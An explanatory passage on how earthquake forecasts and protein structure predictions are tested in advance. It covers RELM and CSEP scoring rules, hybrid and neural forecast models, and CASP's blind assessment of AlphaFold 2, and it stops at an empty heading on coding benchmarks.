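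Later testers mostly compare forecasts by information gain per earthquake. Call the new forecast A and the reference model B. For each of the N earthquakes that occurred, take the number that A expected in that earthquake's bin, aᵢ, and the number that B expected there, bᵢ. If A and B also stand for the total numbers that the two forecasts expected, the gain of A over B is

G = (1/N) × Σ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ) − (A − B)/N

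This is the difference between the two forecasts' Poisson log-likelihoods, divided by the number of earthquakes. The first term is higher when A's expected numbers are higher than B's in the bins where earthquakes occurred. The second subtracts the amount by which A's expected total exceeds B's, divided by the number of earthquakes. Without it, a forecaster could win by inflating every number. Suppose B's expected total is 20, 20 earthquakes occur, and every number in A is double the one in B. The first term is ln 2, or 0.69, and the second subtracts (40 − 20)/20 = 1. The result is −0.31, so A scores worse than B.

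If both forecasts have the same expected total, the second term is zero. A gain of 0.25 then means that the earthquakes were, on (geometric) average, e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 times as probable under A as under B. These ratios multiply, so after 20 earthquakes the whole record is e^(0.25 × 20) = e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under A as under B.

Gains of this size matter to seismologists. Bayona and colleagues report gains close to 0.25 for two models that other researchers had made by combining RELM forecasts, measured on the same earthquakes used to fit the models. Werner and colleagues calculated that a perfect forecast, made with hindsight by putting exactly one expected earthquake in each bin where one occurred, would have scored about −10 on a set of ten Italian earthquakes. Typical real forecasts scored around −100. The difference is a gain of 9 per earthquake, or a factor of about 8,000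 in probability.

A positive gain may still be luck, particularly if it comes from only two or three earthquakes. RELM's first comparative test used simulation to check for this. The testers assumed that one forecast was correct, generated imaginary earthquakes from it, and checked whether the real result was unusually bad for that forecast. They then repeated the test assuming the other forecast was correct. *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models* (Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2010) proposed quicker alternatives, and CSEP adopted a version of Student's t-test, known as the T-test. It uses the variation in gain from one earthquake to the next to calculate a margin of error for the average gain.

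### Known faults in the rules

The most serious fault was the assumption that earthquake numbers follow a Poisson distribution. Earthquakes cluster, so their numbers vary far more from period to period than that distribution allows. Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues divided the Californian record from 1932 to 2004 into 29 periods of two and a half years. The periods averaged 15.45 earthquakes with a standard deviation of 9.99, whereas a Poisson distribution with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 3.9.

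A negative binomial distribution has a second parameter that allows for the extra variation. If the ratio of variance to mean is the same as in those 29 periods, the forecast of 20 earthquakes in the worked example above implies about a 16% chance of 31 or more, so it passes comfortably. The Poisson version of the number test therefore fails good forecasts too often. Werner and colleagues examined 20 five-year periods in the Italian record and found four outside the Poisson limits, when one would be expected by chance. They called the participants' agreement to use the Poisson distribution "problematic".

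The RELM testers knew of the problem but applied the Poisson tests anyway, because the participants had agreed to them and had stated their forecasts in that form. Switching to a better distribution, though easy to defend, would have changed the standard for passing after some of the earthquakes had already occurred.

Clusters distort the spatial test too. On 28 December 2016, three earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 to 5.6 struck a single cell near Hawthorne, Nevada. The test counted them as three independent events, which lowered one leading forecast's score by about 20 points. Bayona and colleagues introduced a version that scores only whether a cell had any earthquakes, which reduced the loss from that cell to about 6 points. In an extreme case, so many earthquakes followed Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 that, according to the 2018 review, the one-year forecasts there became meaningless.

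Testers have replaced some of the original rules. An early likelihood test combined number, place and magnitude in a single score, but forecasting too many earthquakes lowered the expected score, so a forecast could pass despite that error. Werner and colleagues added a version that fixes the number of earthquakes at the observed total, and Bayona and colleagues no longer report the original. They also show results at a stricter 2.5% significance level because each forecast undergoes several tests. CSEP treats a single failed test as a sign of a possible fault in the model and does not formally reject it.

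Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues showed in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) that the T-test estimates the variation in scores incorrectly, which makes its significance results unreliable. They recommend the related Diebold–Mariano test, which uses daily scores and allows for the similarity between neighbouring days. They also proved that information gain remains valid when earthquakes do not follow a Poisson distribution, as long as each forecast states an expected number. Rankings by information gain therefore stand, but past claims that one model was significantly better than another may need rechecking.

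CSEP makes such rechecking possible by keeping the original forecasts and data. But whoever chooses a new scoring rule can already see the results, so hindsight can influence the choice. When Brehmer and colleagues scored five Italian models under two legitimate rules, one rule ranked a single model first and the other ranked a weighted average of three models first. They prefer the second rule because it is more sensitive to small probabilities of the kind that public authorities have to act on, but this reason would be more convincing if it had been given in advance.

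RELM also left out some kinds of prediction. It had no test for methods that declare alarms, so a group like VAN could not have entered without turning its telegrams into expected numbers of earthquakes for every bin. Jordan's plan for CSEP included standards for alarms, and researchers have since developed tests for them, but the 2018 review still listed electromagnetic and other precursors among the subjects for future experiments. RELM also excluded models that forecast the rupture of particular faults. Testers would need an agreed authority to say which fault had broken, and none existed.

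Finally, letting forecasters leave out cells weakened the contest. Halfway through, eight of the twelve original mainshock forecasts had been tested on only two earthquakes each, because the other earthquakes had struck in areas those forecasts did not cover.

### Who ran the centres and who paid

The US National Science Foundation and the Geological Survey fund SCEC, which paid for much of RELM. The W. M. Keck Foundation, a private charity, then gave SCEC $1.2 million to start CSEP, as Johnson (2006) reported in *Predicting the Big One?*. The Department of Homeland Security later became a supporter.

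The first centre was running at SCEC in Los Angeles by October 2007, with the RELM forecasts and two one-day models. The Swiss university ETH Zurich ran the European centre, which tested forecasts for Italy. The research institute GNS Science housed another in Wellington, New Zealand, and Japan had a fourth. *Preface to the Focus Section* (Michael and Werner, 2018) reports that by 2018 the four centres were evaluating more than 400 models and versions of models. SCEC's *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP)* also lists a centre in China.

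The five people who wrote RELM's statistical rules, including Jackson, also had their own forecasting models in the project, and Jackson co-wrote the forecast that eventually came first. The contest was protected because the group fixed the rules before the earthquakes happened, software did the scoring, and anyone could download the forecasts and check the result. The rules did not always favor the people who wrote them. In the Italian trial on past earthquakes, a forecast by Schorlemmer and Wiemer, two of the five, failed in every ten-year period.

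## What twenty years of advance testing showed about earthquake forecasts

RELM's five-year contest in California ended in December 2010, after 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson made the best forecast, which seismologists call HKJ. Kagan and Jackson had earlier criticised VAN and tested the seismic gap forecasts. HKJ has since become the usual reference model for California.

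### Small earthquakes as a guide to larger ones

HKJ maps where larger earthquakes should strike, using the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981. It spreads each one over the surrounding area and adds up the results. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so California has about a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 5. A map made from small earthquakes is therefore far more detailed than one made from large earthquakes alone.

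To check whether HKJ had won the first five years by luck, Bayona and colleagues scored it and five other RELM forecasts, all unchanged, on the 40 target earthquakes of 2011 to 2020. The table gives each forecast's information gain per earthquake over HKJ. A negative value means HKJ did better.

| What the forecast relied on | 2006–2010 | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Places where earthquake activity had fluctuated strongly | −0.31 | −3.38 |
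| Plate motions, ground deformation and faults | −0.70 | −1.62 |
| Average rate of magnitude 5 earthquakes since 1932 | −1.64 | −2.95 |
| Ground deformation (southern California only) | −0.53 | −0.29 |
| Large earthquakes since 1800 (southern California only) | −1.04 | −0.33 |

HKJ scored best in both periods, although its lead over the two southern Californian forecasts in the second could be due to chance. Five years was long enough to identify the best forecast but too short to rank the others, whose order changed a good deal between periods. The forecast based on fluctuating activity came closest to HKJ in the first period and was the worst of the five in the second. Per earthquake, the record was about 0.73 times as probable under that forecast as under HKJ in the first period, and only 0.03 times in the second.

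The forecasts did worse on the total number of earthquakes. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, found that several mainshock forecasts, including the mainshock version of HKJ, passed the number test for 2006 to 2010 but predicted too many earthquakes for the next five years. Two models that the US Geological Survey uses for hazard maps passed in both periods, but they tended to underestimate the number of earthquakes when Strader and colleagues tested them on the 40 years from 1967.

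California was unusually quiet in the decade after 2010, with 40 target earthquakes compared with 83 in the 1990s, and every forecast that Bayona and colleagues tested failed the Poisson number test. HKJ, the most informative forecast available, also failed the spatial test, even in the version that counts a cluster in one cell only once. It gave low probabilities to many of the places where earthquakes struck.

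### Combined models that failed on new earthquakes

Since the RELM forecasts drew on different data, combining them might produce something better than HKJ. In 2014 a group led by David Rhoades built 16 such hybrids. Each one starts with HKJ's expected number of earthquakes in a bin and multiplies it by a factor that depends on a second forecast:

hybrid rate = HKJ rate × exp(a + b × [ln(1 + r)]ᶜ)

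Here r is the second forecast's rate in that cell, and the factor is larger where r is higher. Rhoades's group chose a, b and c to give the best score on the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010, using 31 earthquakes for the whole of California and 22 for the south. Some hybrids added a third forecast in the same way.

Most of the hybrids scored better than HKJ on those earthquakes. Bayona and colleagues list five whose gains were statistically significant, although elsewhere in the paper they count only one. CSEP then tested all 16 on the earthquakes of 2011 to 2020, and none was significantly better than HKJ. The three most promising hybrids did worse than HKJ alone.

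| HKJ combined with | Gain on the earthquakes used for fitting | Gain on new earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plate motions, ground deformation and faults | about 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Fluctuating activity | about 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Ground deformation (southern California) | about 0.5 | −0.68 |

Rhoades's group had tried to guard against this. A model with adjustable settings always fits past data a little too well, so the group reduced each hybrid's score with a standard statistical correction. With three settings and 31 earthquakes, the correction takes off about 0.1 per earthquake. But on new earthquakes, the hybrids scored between 0.67 and 1.18 below their corrected scores. The correction assumes that new earthquakes will follow the same pattern as the old ones, which the group couldn't check with the data it already had.

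Bayona and colleagues, who included Rhoades, think the main cause was an unstable fit. With so few earthquakes, the best settings for one five-year period could be quite different from those for the next. The simplest example is the hybrids for southern California, which forecast 44 earthquakes a decade because 22 had struck during the five years used for fitting, including those around a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 2010. Only 13 to 16 struck in the next ten years, depending on the exact region.

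They suggest other causes too. Some of the added forecasts became less accurate over time, as the first table shows. Multiplying the forecasts made this worse, because low rates in the second forecast reduced HKJ's rates in some cells where earthquakes then struck. The decade also had only one earthquake above magnitude 7 and no large ones on the major known faults, where forecasts based on faults and ground deformation might do better. That last explanation may be right, but testing it could take decades.

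GEAR1, a global hybrid of two forecasts, provides some evidence for the main explanation. It was calibrated on 1,085 earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more, and after 651 new earthquakes it was still outperforming both forecasts.

### How many earthquakes a test needs

The lack of a significant gain is weak evidence against the hybrids, because the test could have missed a real improvement. Suppose one forecast's gain over another typically varies by about 1 from one earthquake to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain G at the usual 5% level, testers need about

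N = (2.8 / G)²

earthquakes. For a gain of 0.25, that is about 125 earthquakes. California had four target earthquakes a year from 2011 to 2020, so the test would take about 31 years. With only 13 earthquakes, testers could reliably detect nothing smaller than a gain of about 0.8, so the ground-deformation hybrid would probably have missed significance even if its gain of 0.5 had been real.

The change of sign is stronger evidence. On the same assumption, the average gain over 13 earthquakes has a standard error of about 0.28, and this hybrid's gain fell by 1.18, or more than four standard errors. The gains of the two statewide hybrids in the table also fell by more than four standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why their gains disappeared.

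Testers can get results sooner by including smaller earthquakes. CSEP did this with its next-day models, which it ran from August 2007 to August 2018. Many of these are versions of the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), in which every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. In its simplest form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ k × e^(a(m − M₀)) × g(t − s)

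The first term, μ, is a steady background rate. The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, each with magnitude m and time s. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the data, and k and a are estimated from past earthquakes. With a = 2.3, an earthquake of magnitude 6 triggers ten times as many aftershocks as one of magnitude 5. The function g makes each earthquake's effect fade with time, and fuller versions of the model also make it fade with distance. Government agencies in several countries use ETAS for public forecasts.

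*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, published in 2026, scored 27 next-day models, which had produced more than 50,000 forecasts. During the test, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more struck. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. The magnitude result is less impressive than it looks, because the models probably passed largely by using the Gutenberg–Richter law. Bayona and colleagues had left out the magnitude test in 2022 because every forecast used that law.

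Newer models and those calibrated on smaller earthquakes did best, and Bayona, Serafini and colleagues interpret this as a sign that forecasting has improved. But they report in their supplementary material that the gains from using smaller earthquakes were not statistically significant when they compared otherwise similar models. There was also little data on the larger earthquakes that matter most to the public. In two test periods covering most of 2013 to 2018, only 7 and 6 earthquakes reached magnitude 4.95. Although the testing centre was automated, system failures destroyed some forecasts, especially after 2016, and a licensing problem ended the run of one well-known model.

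The surviving forecasts are now public, so developers can compare new models with them. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) compares them with UCERF3-ETAS, which combines ETAS with a detailed model of California's faults. UCERF3-ETAS scored better than the older models in most periods, but not during swarms, which are clusters of earthquakes without one dominant shock. The comparison gives the newer model an advantage, because its developers published it in 2017, after most of the test earthquakes had happened.

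### A ten-year test in Italy

A ten-year experiment in Italy began in 2010 under similar rules. In *Evaluation of a decade long prospective earthquake forecasting*, Iturrieta and colleagues scored the models on several measures, since each captures only part of a forecast's quality. The best models used earthquake catalogues covering more than a century, together with information about faults. No model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space, though those with fault information came closer.

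The rankings stayed stable over the decade, and Iturrieta and colleagues suggest that ten years in Italy may be enough to separate good forecasts from poor ones. But the result depends on which models and years the testers compare. In *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts for 2014 to 2021 and found that smoothing the locations of small earthquakes worked best in both Italy and California, though they warned that they had little test data. Fault information may well help in Italy, but neither experiment had enough large earthquakes to show how much.

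### A neural network and a simpler rival

In August 2018 *Nature*'s news service announced that artificial intelligence "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". The headline referred to the study by DeVries and colleagues, which used a neural network to estimate which small blocks of ground around a large earthquake would have aftershocks, based on calculated changes in underground stress. Mignan and Broccardo later matched its performance with a model that had two adjustable numbers.

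DeVries and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen block with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen block without them, so guessing gives 0.5. Their network reached 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, a traditional measure of how far an earthquake pushes nearby faults towards slipping.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced the 0.85 and then got the same figure from a single measure of stress. They pointed out that the same research group had already published an AUC of about 0.85 for simple stress measures in 2017. They also tried a formula without any stress calculation:

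score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀(r) + 1.16 log₁₀(d)

Here r is the distance from the rupture and d is the average slip on the fault, both in metres. With 1 metre of slip, a place 10 km away scores 0.71 and one 100 km away scores 0.19. The formula's AUC was 0.86, slightly better than the network's. At the usual threshold of 0.5, only 5.4% of the blocks that either method marked as dangerous had aftershocks.

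The 2018 claim relied on a weak reference model, and a prospective test would not have fixed that. If DeVries and colleagues had tested their network on new earthquakes but still compared it only with Coulomb stress, the network would probably have scored higher again.

### A real-time contest in China

The University of Texas at Austin announced in 2023 that its AI system had correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes a week ahead during a seven-month trial in China. The trial was prospective because it was part of a contest in which entrants had to submit forecasts before each week began. The university reported 14 successful predictions, one missed earthquake and eight false alarms. A success meant an earthquake within about 200 miles of the predicted place and close to the predicted magnitude.

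The 70% figure fits a count of correct weeks. The trial lasted 30 weeks, and if each week had one outcome, the system correctly predicted 14 weeks with earthquakes and seven quiet weeks, or 21 out of 30. The figure doesn't match the share of earthquakes predicted, which was 14 out of 15 (93%), or the share of alarms that were correct, which was 14 out of 22 (64%).

A rule that predicted an earthquake every week would have been right about the timing in 15 of those weeks. Getting the location right would have taken some luck, but a circle with a 200-mile radius covers more ground than Italy, and a guesser could centre it on the most active area. To show skill, the system would have to beat such a rule, or ETAS, under the same tolerances.

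The university's entry came first out of about 600, but with that many entrants, some would do well by luck. If each had an even chance of being right every week, about 13 would be right in 21 or more of the 30 weeks. Predicting a place and magnitude is harder than calling a coin toss, so this calculation overstates the role of chance. Running the winning system unchanged for another 30 weeks would be a much better test, because it would then be a single entry chosen in advance.

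### Neural models against ETAS

Recent studies of neural models often use ETAS as the reference model, but they test on past earthquakes. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared ETAS with five neural models that earlier papers had presented as good at earthquake forecasting. None did better than ETAS overall on Californian data.

They also found two faults in the benchmark of earthquakes around Japan behind many of the earlier claims. Its creators had left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011 and its aftershocks. They had also alternated training and test periods instead of splitting the data by date, so a model could train on an earthquake's aftershocks and then be tested on the weeks just before them.

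Stockman and colleagues ran CSEP's tests on ETAS and two of the neural models for each day of the test period. On southern California's standard catalogue, ETAS passed the spatial test on 88.3% of days, and the neural models passed on 51.1% and 6.1%. The gap was smaller on the statewide catalogue, where ETAS passed on 92.0% of days and the neural models on 68.6% and 88.6%. The neural models did relatively well in quiet periods and badly after large earthquakes. One likely reason is that they ignored the magnitudes of past earthquakes, which ETAS uses. The study therefore shows that these five models are worse than ETAS, but not whether better-designed networks would be.

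*EPBench* (2025) is less favourable to ETAS. It scored yes-or-no predictions, and about 90% of ETAS's alarms were false. The neural models raised fewer false alarms but missed most earthquakes. However, ETAS produces expected earthquake rates, so its false-alarm figure depends heavily on how high a rate the testers require before counting it as an alarm.

Two papers from 2026 report better results for neural models. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fed the output of ETAS into a neural network. The combined model predicted the timing of earthquakes better than ETAS alone in central Italy's 2016–2017 sequence and in several Californian catalogues. It did not consistently predict magnitudes better, and it does not forecast locations.

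Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, adapted a type of image-generation model to map future aftershocks. Zhu trained it on earthquakes from 1990 to 2023 and tested it on 80 large and moderate earthquakes from 2024 and 2025. It placed aftershocks more accurately than the US Geological Survey's public forecasting method, which spreads them in a circle around the main earthquake. Aftershocks tend to follow the fault, and the model could often infer the fault's direction from the first hour and a half of data. In southern California, the model matched or slightly beat versions of ETAS tuned to each area.

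Zhu calls the 2024–2025 data a "strictly prospective test set", but the test was pseudo-prospective, because the earthquakes were on record before the paper appeared. The gains over the Geological Survey's method are broad enough that hindsight probably does not explain all of them. The lead over ETAS is small, though, and the hybrids' much larger gains disappeared on new data.

Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, shows how easily a small advantage can disappear. The paper re-examines Alim's earlier neural model for weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia. The network's error was 6.6% lower than a simple linear model's. When Alim gave the linear model a separate average level for each map cell, the network's advantage fell to 3.4% and was no longer significant. The remaining advantage came from a single week in a single cell, out of 4,420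 week-cell combinations, and without it the network was 0.7% worse.

Alim then froze the analysis, fitted every model on data up to the end of 2023 and recorded some predictions about the results before downloading the earthquake data for 2024 to September 2026. Three of the predictions failed, which Alim reports in the paper. The new data did support an earlier finding that Poisson forecasts underestimate the probability of weeks with several earthquakes. In the original test period, a Poisson version of ETAS had forecast 0.72 cases of three or more earthquakes in one cell in one week, but six occurred.

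## Blind tests of protein structure prediction

Biologists can test predictions of protein shapes within months, whereas seismologists can wait years for enough earthquakes to test a forecast. Protein predictions can be tested sooner because laboratories are always working out new shapes. Since 1994 the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have run a blind test every two years, using shapes that laboratories have not yet published. The 2020 round confirmed that the structure-prediction program AlphaFold 2 was a large advance in AI.

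A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but determining the structure by experiment is slow and sometimes fails. So for half a century they have tried to calculate the structure from the sequence.

In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did less well in real use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP to test how well the methods worked. In the first round, predictions for proteins that did not resemble any with a known structure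 were essentially random. After the second round, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

### How a round works

Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have solved, or expect to solve soon, but have not made public. The organisers release only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit a predicted structure, or model, and automatic servers have 72 hours. These time limits come from *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. The assessors see group numbers instead of names, and the rules for the latest round bar them from competing in the categories they judge (CASP, 2026).

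The predictors therefore don't know the answers, and the assessors don't know who made each prediction. But CASP is only partly prospective, because some laboratories have already solved their structures when the predictions come in. The test depends on those laboratories keeping their results secret, whereas a test on next year's earthquakes requires no such secrecy.

The rules also limit cherry-picking. A group can submit up to five models of a protein, but it must label one as its first choice. CASP can rank groups on first choices alone, so that a lucky guess in another model doesn't improve a group's rank.

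### The main score

Since its third round, CASP has measured accuracy with GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its true position. It then works out the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

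GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein has 60 residues within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 92 within 4 and all 100 within 8. Its score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares the errors before averaging them, so a few large errors can give a good model a poor score. If 90 of a model's 100 residues are exactly right and a loose tail of 10 is 30 ångströms out of place, the deviation is √(10 × 30² / 100) ≈ 9.5 ångströms, a poor result, although the GDT_TS is 90.

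Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale:

| GDT_TS | What the model gets right |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Very little; it is largely random |
| About 50 | The overall fold |
| About 70 | The overall fold and the local shape |
| Above 80 | More and more of the fine detail |
| Above 95 | As much as a model built from experimental data |

Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical ceiling lower, at about 90. Experiments have errors too, and in earlier rounds even the best models of the easiest proteins scored only about 90.

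### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

Progress largely stopped between the fifth round, in 2002, and the twelfth, in 2016. In the 2018 round, deep learning raised the best scores on the hardest proteins from around 40 to over 60. The first AlphaFold, from Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind, won that round, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best models scored below 60. The organisers had divided the proteins into 96 units for scoring, and they treated a score of 90 as matching experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 2 met that standard on about two-thirds of the units, and another group beat it on only four.

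CASP also ranks groups by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model beats the average entry for the same target. CASP's ranking table, *TS Analysis*, lists a total of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 over 92 units, or 2.65 per unit. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 90.8, or 0.99 per unit.

The assessors were suspicious at first. In August 2020 they knew the leader only as group 427, and one of them, Nick Grishin, said it was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, proposed a test that they thought nobody could cheat on. They had held X-ray data on a protein from a microbe's cell membrane for almost ten years but could not work out its structure. X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to determine a structure, but an accurate enough model can supply it.

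With group 427's model, they solved the structure easily. That model scored about 80. The next best scored about 55 and had the right overall fold, but too many local errors to help much in solving the structure. AlphaFold 2 had therefore helped produce the structure that the assessors scored it against, but that structure also had to fit X-ray data collected years earlier. Nobody knew the structure when the predictions came in, so the test was fully prospective for this protein.

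By the end of that year's conference, Moult was calling the problem solved for single protein chains. Researchers could accept this quickly because DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, the scoring method or the judges, and because they could compare its results with those of earlier rounds. There was also evidence that the program was doing more than copying known structures. CASP sorts its targets by similarity to proteins of known structure, and in the hardest class, where targets have no detectable relatives, 75% of the best models scored 80 or more.

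DeepMind's conference talk gave less detail about its method than CASP expects, which caused some controversy, and the full description and code came out in 2021. Assessors could still check the predictions, because they needed only the experimental structures to do so. But DeepMind had run the program itself and had not entered the category for automatic servers, so the 2020 round tested the company's staff and software together. The earthquake testing centres avoid this problem by running the models themselves.

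Other groups' later results with the software largely removed that doubt. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports that no group stood out in the 2022 round, and that most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on protein structure prediction.

### What is now routine and what is still hard

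Predicting the structure of single proteins is now mostly routine. In the 2024 round, CASP16, the best models were barely more accurate than in 2022, probably because they had reached the limit set by experimental error. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the entrants got the overall fold of every target right. Large proteins are still harder. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers count 21 units on which even the best model scored below 90, and only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

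Most proteins work in complexes with other molecules, and the structures of these complexes are harder to predict than those of single proteins. The best models of protein complexes averaged about 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of how well they predicted which residues touch across the boundary between two proteins. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially difficult, probably because the two proteins did not evolve together, so their sequences contain few clues about how they fit. The most successful group on these antibody complexes did poorly on three of the eight.

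Blind tests can correct exaggerated claims, as they did for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds. Some researchers had announced that deep learning had solved the prediction of RNA and DNA structures. In CASP16 and a later public contest, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

The organisers also ran AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, as a reference model. In most categories the best group did slightly better than AlphaFold alone, often by generating more candidate structures or preparing the input sequences more carefully.

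CASP's charts of progress often show the best model that any group submitted for each target. Someone who doesn't know the true structure can't choose the best of 100 models, so these charts overstate what a single method can do. For single proteins, complexes and RNA, the best individual group in 2024 scored lower than this combination of the best models from all groups.

For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers chose the areas where deep learning had done badly, including antibodies, RNA and proteins with few known relatives. The results conference opened in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, announced that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several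 prediction programs and selects among the models they produce. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether antibodies have become easier to predict.

### Why the test worked

After DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team, Moult told Scientific American that the company had picked a problem where it could show success or failure "in a clean way". A clean result is possible mainly because CASP gets its hidden answers from outside the competition. Laboratories determine structures for their own research, so each round has new questions that nobody had to invent. In research mathematics, by contrast, the people setting a test may have to produce the unpublished answers themselves. In 2024, 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries supplied the 101 targets that the assessors scored. In a call for targets, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues offer such groups a modest incentive,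 an invitation to co-author papers in a special journal issue.

CASP uses dozens of proteins in one summer, so a large difference between methods shows up quickly. By comparison, the Californian earthquake contest had only 31 target earthquakes in five years. But CASP can use only proteins that laboratories happen to be working on. In 2024 the organisers wanted a larger and more representative set of proteins that switch between several shapes, and only partly succeeded. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP targets are also harder on average than a newly solved structure picked at random.

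The answers are also physical measurements, so assessors do not have to rely on opinion to judge a predicted structure. The measurements can still be wrong. Two of AlphaFold 2's worst apparent failures in 2020 were on structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that infers distances between atoms from their magnetic behaviour. For one of them, the best predicted structures fitted the underlying measurements better than the experimental structure did. Blaming the experiment after seeing the scores could easily become a way to excuse bad predictions, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues had separate data to support the explanation, and they left the low scores in their results.

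The main score was more than twenty years old when AlphaFold 2 appeared, so nobody could have designed it to favour or penalise the program. However, CASP's rules are looser than those of the earthquake centres, because assessors may add new measures after the predictions are in. To limit the effect of hindsight, the organisers also apply the previous round's criteria where possible, so readers can see what difference a new measure makes.

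CASP's funding is less stable than its scoring. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), supports the centre at the University of California, Davis, that collects and processes the predictions. The grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and a project end date of 31 May 2025. The 2026 round went ahead, and CASP's website still names the institute as its sponsor. But relying on a grant with an end date is risky because CASP is valuable partly for having continued for three decades.

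### Beyond the structure of a single protein

AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 was on a narrower problem than "protein folding" suggests. The program predicted a protein's finished structure, but did not show how the chain reaches that structure or how the protein changes shape when it meets other molecules. Lupas and colleagues accepted that it had solved the basic problem for most proteins, but regarded it as a first step towards answering those other questions.

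Good results in CASP did not always carry over to practical use. In CASP's category for methods that estimate how accurate a model is, the best methods seemed able to pick out nearly the best model available. In 2020 the participants tried such methods on ten proteins of the new coronavirus whose structures nobody knew. The methods differed widely in which models they rated as accurate. Laboratories later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that something about their own test of these methods was misleading.

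Drug discovery also depends on knowing where a small molecule attaches to a protein and how strongly. The 2024 round tested predictions of both, using unpublished data from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia on 228 combinations of protein and molecule. AlphaFold 3 placed the molecules with a median error of just over 1 ångström. The organisers think chemists would need an error of 1 ångström or less, so about half of the predictions were good enough. This result may overstate the program's accuracy, because many of the molecules contained fragments that appear in published structures, and an earlier benchmark had found that such methods are much less accurate on unfamiliar combinations.

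Predictions of binding strength were much poorer. The assessors compared the predicted order of the molecules, from weakest to strongest binding, with the measured order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The predictions reached only 0.42. Ignoring ties, that means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave the participants the experimental structures and let them try again, but the predictions did not improve.

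## Coding benchmarks and chatbot rankings

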